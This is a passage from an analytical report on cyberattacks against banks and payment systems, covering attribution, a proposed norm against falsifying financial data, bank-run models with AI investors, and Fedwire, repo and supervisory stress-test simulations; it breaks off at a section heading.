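| Ukrainian banks, February 2022 | Russia's GRU | 3 days |
| Bybit, February 2025 | North Korea | 5 days |

The two long delays ended in criminal charges, which require more evidence than a public statement. US officials had been anonymously blaming Iran in the press since 2012. Governments may also have become quicker to name culprits, though five cases are too few to be sure.

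Even three days is a long time in a banking panic. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. An accusation made after the run cannot help the bank, but it may deter future attackers if they expect the victim to identify them eventually. How well this works depends on the punishment. Criminal charges have not stopped North Korea's hackers, who stole more in 2025 than in 2024.

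### A rule against falsifying financial data

Governments have discussed the danger together but promised each other very little. In March 2017, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies warned that malicious use of information technology could disrupt financial services, undermine confidence and endanger financial stability. They promised to make financial services more resilient but did not commit to refrain from attacking them.

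Later that month, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed such a commitment. States would agree not to conduct or knowingly support operations that deliberately corrupt the data or algorithms of financial institutions. They would also respond promptly when another state asked for help against an attack coming from or passing through their territory.

Carnegie chose data integrity because nearly every state has an interest in it. A government may want to spy on its rivals' banks or freeze their assets, but almost none gains if nobody can trust account balances. A narrow rule is also easier to accept because it doesn't restrict spying or sanctions. The request for help makes denials easier to judge, since a state that denies an attack is less believable if it refuses to investigate computers on its own territory.

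The proposal's narrowness is also its main weakness. The proposal would not clearly have covered the DDoS attacks on American and Ukrainian banks, which stopped people from reaching their accounts but did not change their balances. The attacks that wiped computers in South Korea are a borderline case, because they destroyed data without falsifying it. The Bangladesh Bank theft fits the wording better, since it relied on forged instructions, but North Korea is one of the states least likely to keep such a promise. Any rule for states also has to deal with groups like Predatory Sparrow, whose backers, if it has any, can deny knowing about it.

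A rule against falsifying bank balances could help even if some states broke it. It would give victims and their allies an agreed reason to respond together, and it would make falsifying balances more serious than taking a website offline. No publicly known state attack has falsified balances across a whole banking system, so states would be giving up something they have not been seen to do.

### Whether AI weakens restraint

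Even with more capable AI, China would lose money if the market for US government bonds collapsed. But the risk grows if AI enables groups with nothing to lose to do serious damage. Suppose, hypothetically, that five states could stop a country's payments and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 5%. With 50 capable groups, each with the same 1% chance, it is about 40%. The danger can therefore grow even if no existing attacker becomes more reckless, though a group with AI may still lack the inside knowledge to damage a settlement system.

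AI could also weaken restraint by making financial systems easier to break into. A state that needs years and its best specialists to get into a clearing house will think hard before using that access, because the victim will probably find the intruders and shut them out. If AI can regain access quickly and with little expert help, the state has less reason to save it for a war. More precise targeting with AI could weaken restraint too, by making the damage easier to confine. Agents that act on their own might strengthen it, because the state that launched them could not be sure where they would stop.

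It is uncertain how much AI will hinder efforts to identify attackers. Brianna Rosen, quoted by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that attribution becomes much harder when autonomous agents can change tactics in real time and hide their origins. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and reused code, as they did in South Korea, but AI could write new code for every attack. Attackers still have to rent servers, collect money and communicate with one another, however, and spies can learn about an operation without examining any code.

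The public may know little about an attack while it is going on, as events in Ghana in late November 2026 show. *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) reported that several banks had outages lasting about a week and that the central bank lowered daily transfer limits. The central bank called the threat an "agent swarm", according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026). The phrase usually means many AI agents working together, but The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026) notes that the central bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI.

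On 1 December, a minister told Parliament that the authorities knew who was behind the attacks, without naming anyone, according to Ghana MMA's *Gov't has identified suspects behind Cyberattacks on banks* (2026). Ghana MMA's *Cyber attack* (2026) reports that he announced six arrests two days later, while eight banks were still restoring their online services. If the attackers did use AI and the police have the right people, AI did not keep them hidden for long. Nobody has publicly linked the attacks to a state.

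### The Atlantic Council's case for a new kind of financial warfare

The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* predicts "AI-enabled financial operations", in which states use AI agents to manipulate markets, disrupt payments and spread false news in one continuous campaign. The agents would learn from the defenders' reactions and profit from the panic they caused, for instance by short-selling a bank's shares before attacking it. Such campaigns would be hard to trace and too fast for officials used to working at human speed.

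The claims about theft have the best evidence. The Atlantic Council cites North Korea's theft of $2 billion in 2025, and CrowdStrike gives nearly the same figure. CrowdStrike also reports that one North Korean group doubled its operations with the help of AI-generated identities, while another tripled its pace using fake recruiters and simulated video meetings. Both groups used AI mainly to deceive people, and neither was trying to crash a market.

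The case for including Russia rests on ransomware gangs such as Conti, which the Atlantic Council links to the Kremlin and which took hundreds of millions of dollars from Western companies. It is harder to show that the gangs were serving a military plan and not just enriching themselves with the state's tolerance. An FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-enabled schemes measures fraud, not attempts to destabilise markets.

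The case against China mostly concerns what it might do with data obtained from Western firms. CrowdStrike also reports China-linked intrusions at financial institutions in the Philippines, Indonesia and Brazil, but describes them as intelligence gathering. No public evidence shows that anyone has used such access to sabotage a bank.

The Atlantic Council presents its most alarming scenarios as hypothetical. In one, hackers time a ransomware attack to coincide with bets against the shares of regional US banks. In another, China trades on stolen satellite data about harvests while Russia disrupts the satellites that carry banking traffic. Most elements of these scenarios exist separately, but no known attack has combined them.

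The Atlantic Council says that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected signs that an adversary had subtly altered the data feeding their trading models. If true, this would be the only case here of a state-style integrity attack on the markets themselves. But the Atlantic Council names no institution, attacker or source, and says that the details are confidential. Researchers can fool trading models with small changes to their inputs, so the method is plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it that month.

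## What economic models say about attacks and runs

Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) argued in *Cyber risk as systemic risk* that timing matters more than the choice of target for an attacker who wants to cause a financial crisis. They thought even a very severe attack would be highly unlikely to cause a crisis in normal times. Economists' models of runs help show when this argument holds and how AI could change it.

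### Why timing matters

Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae distinguish the root cause of a crisis from its trigger. The root cause is excessive risk-taking by financial institutions, which often shows up beforehand as rapid growth in lending. Once the risks have built up, many events can set off the crisis. In 1914 the trigger was the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, after which fear of war and of failed cross-border payments threw markets into crisis before the fighting began. A computer failure does not make banks take reckless risks, so on this view it can only be a trigger. If the risks have not built up, markets recover fairly quickly, as they did after the flash crash of 2010.

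Danielsson and colleagues thought that if a country's cash machines, or even its whole payment system, had failed for a few days in 2016, people would have been annoyed but would have waited for the authorities to fix it. The same failure could have been disastrous on 1 October 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. People were withdrawing their money from banks, and Britain and the euro area were perhaps only hours from running out of cash.

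In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) explains why an attack that coincides with a crisis would do more harm than the same attack on a calm day. Central bankers and bank managers would already be in emergency meetings. If a bank missed a payment, nervous lenders would suspect that it was insolvent, whereas on a calm day they would blame its computers. And if the attack had disabled the payment system, emergency loans from the central bank might not reach the banks that needed them.

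An attacker would be unlikely to hit such a moment by chance. Danielsson and colleagues count about one systemic crisis every 42 years in a rich country, including some fairly mild ones. If the worst phase of each crisis lasted three months, an attack at a random time would have about a 1 in 170 chance of falling in that phase.

An attacker who waits for a period of stress can do much better, because stress is easy to see in volatile prices and banks' borrowing costs. A state could also create the stress itself, for example by disabling a smaller bank first or by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. False news has long moved markets. In 1814 a man in uniform arrived in Dover and announced that Napoleon was dead, and London market prices rose until traders learned that the news was false.

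In 2016, Danielsson and colleagues thought that only the largest states could manage such an attack, partly because the attacker might have to stay hidden inside several systems for years or decades. They also doubted that a state with such resources would need a cyberattack, since it could cause a panic by threatening world trade or seizing foreign assets. AI could weaken the argument about staying hidden, because an attacker whose tools can break into a bank within days can wait until markets are in trouble before breaking in.

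The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would recognise the disruption as temporary. That is reasonable when cash machines stop working, but less so after an integrity attack, when nobody can say how long the repairs will take. Danielsson later warned, more convincingly, that each attack the system absorbs on a calm day makes officials more confident that they can handle attacks of that size, although they have not faced one in a crisis. The supplier outage and the attack on ION could easily have had this effect.

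### A simple model of a run

Economists often study runs with a global game, a model in which many participants decide whether to withdraw and each has slightly different information about how strong the system is. The participants could be companies that keep their payroll money at a bank. According to *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2022), deposits of this kind make up about 60% of what US banks borrow without collateral from firms and institutions, and are typically the first to be withdrawn in a run.

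Let *s* be the strength of the system, which fails if the share of investors who leave is at least *s*. A system with a strength of 0.6 fails if at least 60% of them leave. Leaving costs an investor *c*, which covers fees, lost interest and perhaps a poor selling price. If the system fails, leaving beforehand saves her *b*, which is more than *c*. Compared with staying, leaving therefore gains her *b* − *c* if the system fails and loses her *c* if it survives.

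If everyone knew *s* exactly, the model could not predict whether the system would survive at any strength between 0 and 1. Investors would do whatever they expected the others to do, so the system would fail if they all expected each other to leave and survive if they all expected each other to stay. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026) reviews how economists avoid this problem by adding a little uncertainty.

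Suppose each investor gets a reading of the system's strength that contains a small private error. Anyone whose reading is below zero leaves, because the system will probably fail whatever the others do. An investor with a slightly higher reading knows that those people will leave, so she leaves too, and the same reasoning then applies to someone with a reading slightly higher than hers. Anyone whose reading is high enough to suggest that the system could survive even if everybody left will stay, which gives people with slightly lower readings more reason to stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, with investors leaving if their readings are below it and staying if they are above it.

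We can find the strength at which the system fails by considering an investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff. She does not know whether her error is higher or lower than other people's, so her reading is equally likely to have any rank, from lowest to highest. Everyone with a lower reading leaves, so from her point of view the share of investors leaving is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

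Call the critical strength *s*\*. The chance that at least a share *s*\* will leave is 1 − *s*\*, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has a 40% chance of being at least 0.6. Leaving saves her *b* with that probability and costs her *c* for certain. At the cutoff she is indifferent between leaving and staying, so

*b*(1 − *s*\*) = *c*, which gives *s*\* = 1 − *c*/*b*.

The system fails if its strength is below *s*\*. When the errors are very small, almost everyone leaves a system just below this threshold and stays with one just above it.

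### The same attack on two different days

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that leaving costs 4 and saves 10 if the system fails, so the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The system has a strength of 0.9 on a calm day and 0.7 on a day of stress, and an attack removes 0.2. If faster tools cut the cost of leaving to 2, because a program that sells at the first sign of trouble gets a better price, the threshold rises to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

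| | Strength before attack | Strength after attack | Leaving costs 4 (threshold 0.6) | Leaving costs 2 (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0.9 | 0.7 | Survives | Fails |
| Day of stress | 0.7 | 0.5 | Fails | Fails, even without the attack |

When leaving costs 4, the attack succeeds only on the day of stress. The attack that day leaves the system with a strength of 0.5, which would be enough for it to survive if more than half the investors stayed. They leave because each expects too many others to leave, and leaving is sensible given that expectation. When leaving costs 2, the attack also succeeds on the calm day, although it does no more damage than before.

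Danielsson states in his slides that the condition of the system matters more than the size of the shock. In this simple model, damage from the attack and weakness from earlier stress add up, so his claim holds only if the strength of the system varies more from day to day than attacks vary in size. An attack has to remove more than 0.3 to succeed on the calm day and more than 0.1 on the day of stress, so one that removed 0.4 would succeed on both. The attack on the American banks' supplier disrupted well under 1% of the money sent over Fedwire, so an attack on Fedwire itself would be far larger than any on record and might succeed even on a calm day.

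The argument for timing is stronger if stress also increases the damage, as it would if the officials who should respond were busy elsewhere. An attack that removed 0.2 on a calm day might then remove 0.3 on a bad one. Nobody has measured this effect, and the model provides no way to do so. Even the strength of a real banking system has no agreed unit, although researchers can roughly estimate it from banks' balance sheets.

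### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of AI investors

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) apply a global game to a market where some investors are AI systems and the rest are people. They treat an AI system as a rational agent that maximises its payoff. In their account, financial firms try to earn as much as they can on most days without going bankrupt, but when a crisis seems near, they put survival first and abruptly change their behaviour.

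Their investors pay a cost to stay in the market, such as interest on borrowed money, and earn a reward if there is no crisis. Those who leave get nothing either way. The system fails if its strength is below the cost of staying divided by the reward. This is the same game with the payoffs written differently. An investor who pays 6 to stay and receives 10 if there is no crisis gives up a profit of 4 by leaving, so the threshold is again 0.6.

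AI investors differ from people in three respects. First, they have more precise information. This doesn't change the threshold, but it changes how many investors withdraw on either side of it. When information is imprecise, some people leave a sound system and others stay in one that will fail. More precise information reduces needless withdrawals above the threshold but makes runs below it more complete. As conditions worsen, the market switches more suddenly from nobody leaving to everybody leaving.

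AI investors also rely on much the same information. They may have similar designs and training data, and many buy market data from the same few suppliers, such as Bloomberg. This undermines the argument for a single threshold, which assumed that no investor knew how her reading compared with everyone else's. If all of them see the same signal and trust it more than their own private information, each can guess what the others will do, and the model may again have two possible outcomes at the same strength. The investors could then switch from one outcome to the other together without communicating. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that even a small amount of coordinated false information could start a crisis. By the same logic, an attacker might achieve more by corrupting one widely used data feed than by breaking into several banks.

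The third difference is speed. In the model, a person who tries to leave succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI system always succeeds. Someone who tries and fails ends up where he would have been had he stayed. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, the threshold becomes

*s*\* = (cost of staying ÷ reward) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

The term in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried. If half of the people who try to leave succeed, again an illustrative figure, the earlier threshold of 0.6 falls to 0.3 when there are no AI investors. It is 0.45 when AI systems make up half of the market and 0.6 when they make up all of it. A system that an attack had weakened to 0.5 would survive until AI systems made up more than two-thirds of the investors.

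In this model, slow people protect the system because those who cannot get out in time cannot bring it down. Replacing them with AI systems removes that protection and makes the remaining people more willing to leave, since they know the AI systems will get out first.

Real firms do have reason to sell quickly. When the investment fund Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, according to Danielsson, whereas Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. People made those decisions, so the episode shows the advantage of selling first but is not evidence of how AI systems would behave.

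Danielsson and Uthemann also predict that crises which used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is plausible, but their model cannot show it because every investor decides once, at the same moment. They discuss sabotage and hostile states, but the model includes no attacker and takes the shock as given. They do not estimate the share of AI investors or the chance that a person gets out in time, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

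### When AI steadies a market

In the same model, AI can also calm markets. An AI system that correctly judges a shock to be manageable will stay in the market, and may buy what frightened people are selling. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and the rare very bad days worse.

The outcome depends heavily on how similar the AI systems are, because if they all run on the same few models, there may be nobody to buy when they sell. It also depends on whether they predict that the central bank will act in time, since an AI system has more reason to pull out if it predicts that help will come too late.

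This model assumes that AI systems have better information than people. That is in some tension with another of Danielsson and Uthemann's arguments, that AI is least reliable in a crisis because it learns from past data and each crisis unfolds in a new way. The data cannot contain the future decisions of politicians and central bankers, who often keep their plans vague on purpose. Danielsson and Uthemann call this wrong-way risk, since firms come to trust AI on ordinary days and then depend on it in a crisis, when it is least reliable.

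If this is right, AI's advantage in precision shrinks just when it would matter most. The outcome then depends on whether the AI systems make the same mistakes. If their mistakes differed, some would withdraw and others would stay, which could prevent a complete run. But they could all withdraw from a sound bank together if they all misread a computer fault as insolvency. They would have very little past data on events like a cyberattack on a major payment system.

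### Why banks may spend too little on security

Banks partly determine how strong the financial system is before an attack by choosing how much to spend on security. Suppose an upgrade would cost a bank $10 million and reduce expected losses by $8 million for that bank and $5 million for other banks. The upgrade is worth buying for the financial system as a whole, but not for the bank paying for it.

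*Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk* (Kashyap and Wetherilt, 2019) gives several reasons to expect such gaps. A successful attack on one bank can undermine confidence in banks that the attackers never touched, and the first bank doesn't bear that harm. A bank choosing software has little reason to care that hundreds of others use the same program, and the software's price doesn't reflect the danger of all of them failing at once. Banks that discover a weakness may keep quiet about it to protect their reputation, even though a warning would help other banks.

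Recovery plans have a similar problem. Each bank may sensibly assume it can call in outside specialists after an attack, but there will not be enough of them if fifty banks call on the same morning. A bank's managers may also shut down a service that customers elsewhere in the system need to keep running, even slowly and by hand. Kashyap and Wetherilt add that recovery is harder if the attackers planted their code long before they used it. Experts believe the NotPetya malware, which permanently destroyed data at several global companies in 2017, had been in the targeted computers for several weeks.

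Anand, Duley and Gai turned this argument into a formal model. In the model, all the banks use a digital service from one outside supplier, and an intruder who gets into any bank can reach the shared service through it. Each bank divides a limited budget between defending the shared service, which benefits everyone, and setting up its own backup arrangements, which benefit only itself. If an attack succeeds, the service goes down for all the banks and their depositors may run.

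Security in this model depends on the weakest member. One bank's spending on security achieves little if the other banks are poorly protected, so each bank's spending makes it more worthwhile for the others to spend. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which all the banks contribute to the shared defences and another in which none does and each looks after its own backups. Even when they contribute, banks are tempted to rely on one another and spend less than would be best for the group. Fear of a run counteracts this temptation, because a bank that might not survive an outage has a strong reason to prevent one.

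Anand, Duley and Gai predict that when attacks become more intense, banks shift money from shared defences to their own backups, because they expect more attacks to get through. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that frontier AI models help both attackers and defenders, but that the difference in costs may favour attackers. If so, banks may spend more on their own backups and less on defending the service they all depend on, which would make sense for each bank but leave the system easier to attack.

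In the published version, Anand, Duley and Gai (2026) find that banks do not always spend too little on security. Money that a bank spends on keeping attackers out can't be invested profitably, which leaves the bank less able to absorb losses if an attack succeeds. When the main danger is a panic that leaves the bank short of cash, banks spend too little on security because they ignore the harm that disrupted payments and lending do to everyone else. When the main danger is insolvency caused by losses from the attack, they spend too much on prevention and keep too little to cover those losses.

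This is close to the reverse of the 2022 result, in which banks spent too little when the risk of a run was low and could spend too much when it was high. The newer version sets up the bank's choice differently, because what lenders charge a bank also depends on how much they expect it to spend on security. When the main danger is a panic, lenders charge less if they expect more spending, which leaves the bank with less debt to repay and less reason to improve its defences further. When the main danger is insolvency, they charge more if they expect more spending, because it leaves less money to cover losses, and the bank responds by spending even more to keep attackers out. Since a change in the set-up can turn underspending into overspending, these models are better evidence that banks will choose the wrong amount than that they will choose too little. The case for underspending rests more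 on Kashyap and Wetherilt's simpler point that a bank does not pay for the harm its failure does to others.

### How well the assumptions hold

The simple run model assumes that investors work out the cutoff by reasoning. Few depositors do anything like this, and people who see a queue outside a bank may just join it. AI investors may behave more as the theory predicts. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports experiments in which language models stayed close to the predicted cutoff when each received slightly different private information, although simpler programs that learned by trial and error withdrew too often.

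In the model, everyone also knows what they stand to lose. After a cyberattack they may not, because a bank that cannot trust its own records cannot tell depositors how much of their money is safe. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) shows that when people do not know how reliable their information is, more of them choose the option whose payoff is certain. For a lender deciding whether to renew a loan, that option is to take the money back, so bad news of unknown reliability can trigger a crisis when equally bad news of known reliability would not. An attacker who leaves people unsure which records are genuine could therefore cause a bigger run than one who visibly destroys some of them.

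An attack can also discourage a run by making it harder to withdraw money. Anand, Duley and Gai cite an argument by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee that a damaged bank may be unable to repay even the first people who ask, so people gain less by being first. Danielsson and Uthemann's formula gives the same result. If an attack blocks half of all withdrawals, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the stressed system survives because it is at 0.5 after the attack. But this protects only the bank whose withdrawals are blocked, and customers of other banks may still run.

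The simple model also omits a central bank. If investors expected emergency lending to halve their losses, leaving would save them 5 instead of 10. With a cost of 4, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and the attack would fail on both days as long as the central bank could still deliver the money.

Finally, the simple model leaves out repair. Real outages eventually end, but businesses hit by ransomware in the second quarter of 2021 were down for 23 days on average, according to figures from the security firm Coveware cited by Anand, Duley and Gai. Their 2022 model separates the temporary outage from damage that remains after service is restored. In that model, only the lasting damage brings a bank down unless depositors are inclined to run, in which case the temporary outage can be enough.

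Repairs help only if they come before investors decide to leave. In the example, the attack on the day of stress reduces the system's strength to 0.5. If technicians restored 0.15 before investors chose, the strength would rise to 0.65 and the system would survive. If AI investors chose within the first few minutes, they would be judging a system at 0.5, and the same repair would come too late. Faster trading can therefore make an attack more dangerous even if the initial damage and the speed of repairs stay the same.

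## What simulations and stress tests find

Models of bank runs show how an attack could lead to a crisis, but not how large its effects would be. To estimate their size, researchers use data on real payments and balance sheets to simulate the loss of a bank or a lender and work out who runs short of money. Supervisors also rehearse attacks with banks. Nearly all these exercises assume the attack has already succeeded, so they provide little evidence about whether attackers can get in.

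### When one of the five largest banks cannot pay

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) carried out a "pre-mortem", an examination of a disaster before it happens. They used records of the payments banks sent through Fedwire in 2018, which averaged $2.85 trillion a day, and of each bank's end-of-day reserves (the money in its account at the Fed). The five most active banks sent nearly half of the money.

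Eisenbach and colleagues supposed that one of these five could receive payments but not send any for a whole day. Fedwire moves money as soon as the sender asks, whether or not the recipient's computers are working, so the stricken bank keeps receiving money it cannot send on. For every day of 2018, they subtracted the stricken bank's payments to each other bank from that bank's reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if this left its reserves more than two standard deviations (a measure of how much they normally vary) below their average over the previous 30 days.

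Suppose a bank usually ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. On the day of the attack it would have ended with $9.5 billion, but $2 billion of that was due from the attacked bank, so it ends with $7.5 billion and counts as impaired.

On average, an attack on one of the five impaired only 6% of banks, but those banks held 38% of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The share is large because the biggest banks send much of their money to one another. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), gives a lower average of 31% of the network.

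The impaired bank in the example still has $7.5 billion and can keep making payments, although its managers would probably start looking for cash. If the outage continued, 37% of institutions would have used up their reserves by the fifth day, and the total shortfall would have grown from $122 billion to $1 trillion. Covering the shortfall would have meant expanding the Fed's balance sheet by more than 20%.

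The simulation assumes that the attacked bank sends no payments, which is harsh. In the real attack on an American supplier, manual workarounds limited the first-day drop in its customers' payments to 46% by value. Banks that did not receive those payments could also borrow, which the simulation does not allow. But the same workarounds would handle a much smaller share of the payments that one of the five largest banks sends.

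### If other banks stop paying too

The basic simulation also assumes that every other bank keeps paying as usual. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* praises the study as a model for assessing such risks but describes this assumption as very unlikely to hold. Eisenbach and colleagues tried an alternative in which a bank stops paying for the rest of the day if the gap between what it has sent and what it has received exceeds its largest such gap in 2018.

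This hoarding made the share of impaired banks only about 1% larger. A bank that stops paying protects its own reserves but drains other banks', and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Hoarding had a bigger effect on the total value of missed payments, which could exceed 2.5 times America's daily economic output. Fedwire normally carries about 35 times daily output, most of it for financial deals, so the missed payments would be about 7% of a normal day's total, though that share reached 35% in the worst cases.

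In this version, banks react only when expected payments don't arrive. Eisenbach and colleagues note that if the attackers announced what they had done, even banks that had received all their payments might hoard cash, and the disruption would be larger than in the simulation.

### Attacks through small banks and shared suppliers

Smaller banks might be easier to break into because they have less to spend on security. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest group of banks whose failure to pay would impair one of the top five. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, a group of banks with less than $10 billion each in assets could have impaired a top-five bank, with 24 banks needed on average. When they added the American branches of foreign banks, which have few assets but make large payments, the number of days rose to 180, and two institutions were typically enough.

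On some of those days, the large bank was close to its threshold, so a small loss was enough to push it over. An attacker would have needed to know the top five banks' reserves to choose such a day, and banks do not publish those figures daily.

A shared supplier would be a more practical target. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of clients to simulate an attack on a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks. The impaired banks, including the clients themselves, held 60% of bank assets on average. The supplier in the real attack had more than 50 clients, but they sent only 0.7% of the money on Fedwire, so the size of a supplier's clients matters more than their number.

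Losing a system that nets payments, such as CHIPS, a private network for large payments, could be worse still. If CHIPS stopped and its members sent every payment in full through Fedwire instead, their extra payments would average about three times their reserves.

### What an attacker gains by choosing the day

An attack would do much more damage on some days than on others, even in a calm year. Because payments rise on predictable dates, an attacker who chose the day using only the public calendar could increase the average impact by about 11%. One who had read the target's records and attacked when its outgoing payments were highest could increase it by about 25%. An attacker with perfect knowledge of every bank's payments could increase it by 63%.

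To measure how much market stress adds to the damage, *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeats the simulation with payments from 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic caused a panic in financial markets. This time it weights banks by their payments instead of their assets. An attack on one of the top five banks would have impaired about 40% of the network on average over the year, and about 60% on 3 March.

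Banks were more vulnerable that month for several reasons. Investors trade more when prices are volatile, so there were more payments to disrupt. The top five banks' share of payments rose by about three percentage points, and their daily payments rose from about four times their reserves to almost six times. Banks also waited until later in the day to pay.

These results support the argument that an attack does more harm when markets are already under stress. But the simulated impact peaked before the panic did. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect American share prices to move, reached its record on 16 March. By then the simulated impact was falling, because the Fed had started supplying banks with large amounts of money in the second week of the month. The simulation counts only reserves, however, so an attack on 16 March might still have done more harm than one at the earlier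 peak, by frightening depositors and lenders.

The length of the outage mattered much more than its timing. Averaged over 2020, extending an attack from one day to five increased the shortfall about ninefold, from $120 billion to $1.1 trillion. A five-day attack in March would have caused a shortfall of almost $1.5 trillion, about a third more than the average for the year. In this simulation, an attacker would therefore do more damage by delaying repairs than by choosing the date.

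### Whether large banks could survive a cyber run

The payment simulations leave out depositors. In *Cyber Runs*, Duffie and Younger (2019) asked whether 12 of the largest US banking groups had enough cash and easily sold assets to meet a rush of withdrawals. They focused on wholesale deposits, which come from companies, funds and other institutions and totalled more than $2.8 trillion in late 2018. These depositors could leave even a bank they considered solvent if they feared being locked out of their accounts.

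For every $100 of wholesale deposits, the 12 groups held about $25 in reserves and another $53 in assets they could sell or borrow against, mainly government bonds and mortgage bonds. Duffie and Younger compared these resources with three levels of withdrawals over 30 days. The mildest, 24%, matched the assumptions behind existing liquidity rules. The others were an "adverse" cyber run of 50% and a "severe" one of 75%. In each case, withdrawals were heaviest at the start.

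The analysis modeled an average bank of the same type as JPMorgan and Citibank, which could sell bonds only as fast as the market normally absorbed them. The bank survived the first two scenarios comfortably and ran moderately short of cash in the third. Its assets would eventually have covered the withdrawals, but it could not sell them fast enough. It could have raised cash sooner by borrowing against the bonds or turning to the Fed. In 1985 the Fed lent the Bank of New York $23 billion after a software failure left it unable to deliver securities.

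The withdrawal rates are the weakest part of this calculation, and Duffie and Younger call them highly conjectural. Silicon Valley Bank lost about 24% of its deposits in one day in 2023, as much as their mildest scenario assumes over a month. An average bank in their sample could have met withdrawals on that scale from its reserves, but it would have had almost nothing left for the next day. Banks that specialise in holding securities for others would have had more trouble, because their liquid assets covered only about half of their wholesale deposits.

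Duffie and Younger also assume that selling bonds does not lower their price and that lenders will still accept them as collateral. They admit that lenders might refuse, for fear that an attack would freeze their cash. A large stock of bonds also helps little if the attack has disabled the systems a bank needs to sell or pledge them.

Payments could slow even if every large bank survived. Frightened companies might move their money into funds that hold government debt, which are safe but have no direct connection to the payment system. About $1.8 trillion of the deposits were for daily business such as payroll, and Duffie and Younger doubt that the funds could handle so many payments at short notice.

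### When a lender disappears from the repo market

Securities firms also depend on short-term loans, and losing a lender can leave them without enough cash even if their own computers work. Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik (2026) simulated the loss of a lender in *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding*, using trading records from November 2019 to November 2024 for the part of the US repo market that BNY Mellon settles. They removed each of 137 lenders in turn for a full day.

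Most of these outages had little effect. But a few lenders were so large that losing one could disrupt more than $100 billion of loans and raise the market's average interest rate by more than half a percentage point. Borrowers would struggle to replace such a lender at short notice, because they need legal agreements with new lenders and tend to trade with the same ones. Of the borrower-lender pairs that trade on a typical day, 97.5% trade again the next day.

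The estimate of how much interest rates would rise is less certain than the estimate of lost loans. Kahn and colleagues derived it from ordinary changes in how much money funds had available to lend, and found that a borrower who lost $1 billion in loans paid about 0.06 percentage points more in interest. They applied this figure to the sudden loss of an entire lender. Rates could rise more than that in a panic, or less if the Fed stepped in.

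Kahn and colleagues also estimated which lenders attackers were most likely to disable. They assumed that a lender had, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disabled on any given day, and adjusted this using ratings from BitSight, which judges firms' security from what is visible on the internet. Earlier research found that firms with poor ratings were 2.6 times as likely to have an incident as highly rated ones.

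The average 1 in 1,000 daily chance of an outage at a lender is assumed for demonstration and is almost certainly too high. With about 97 lenders active on a typical day, it implies about 25 full-day outages a year, and no outages that frequent have been publicly reported. The comparisons between lenders are more useful because they do not depend on the assumed average. Banks and dealers had the worst security ratings, but better security at asset managers, mainly money market funds, would reduce the expected disruption most because asset managers lend so much.

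### What supervisors find when they test real banks

In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB) tested 109 of the banks it supervises. In the scenario, all of a bank's preventive defences had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of its core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and supplied documents. 28 of them also had to carry out a real recovery of their systems, and supervisors visited them.

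The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans, but that some needed to plan for a wider range of attacks, better assess their dependence on suppliers and estimate their losses more accurately. It did not publish results for individual banks or say how long payments would have stopped across the euro area. The banks knew a test was coming, and most only had to describe what they would do.

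The Bank of England has concentrated on payments. In 2022 it asked firms how they would cope with corrupted data in retail payments, and its 2024 test covered large payments between financial firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), the services behind these payments can be so complex and specialised that customers may be unable to switch providers. The American supplier's customers faced the same problem. The Bank told important firms to consider how their decisions in an emergency could affect financial stability, since cutting off a disrupted bank might protect one firm but leave others without money.

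In December 2021, Israel led an exercise with officials from ten countries that simulated an attack on the financial system, according to Reuters. Over ten simulated days, attackers disrupted currency and bond markets and damaged data, while fake news reports caused a run on banks. The officials discussed closing banks in several countries at once and giving borrowers more time to repay. The exercise tested how officials would cooperate, but it provided no evidence that depositors would panic, because the organisers had scripted the run.

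British regulators also run a test called CBEST, which checks whether an attack would succeed instead of assuming that it does. Testers imitate real attackers and try to break into the systems that large institutions use every day. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that testers keep finding weaknesses in ordinary defences, especially in installing patches and controlling who can log in. Patching is also a weakness in the American repo data, where institutions with BitSight's two lowest grades for patching accounted for about $300 billion of trading on an average day, or 13% of the total.

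### What Lloyd's $3.5 trillion measures

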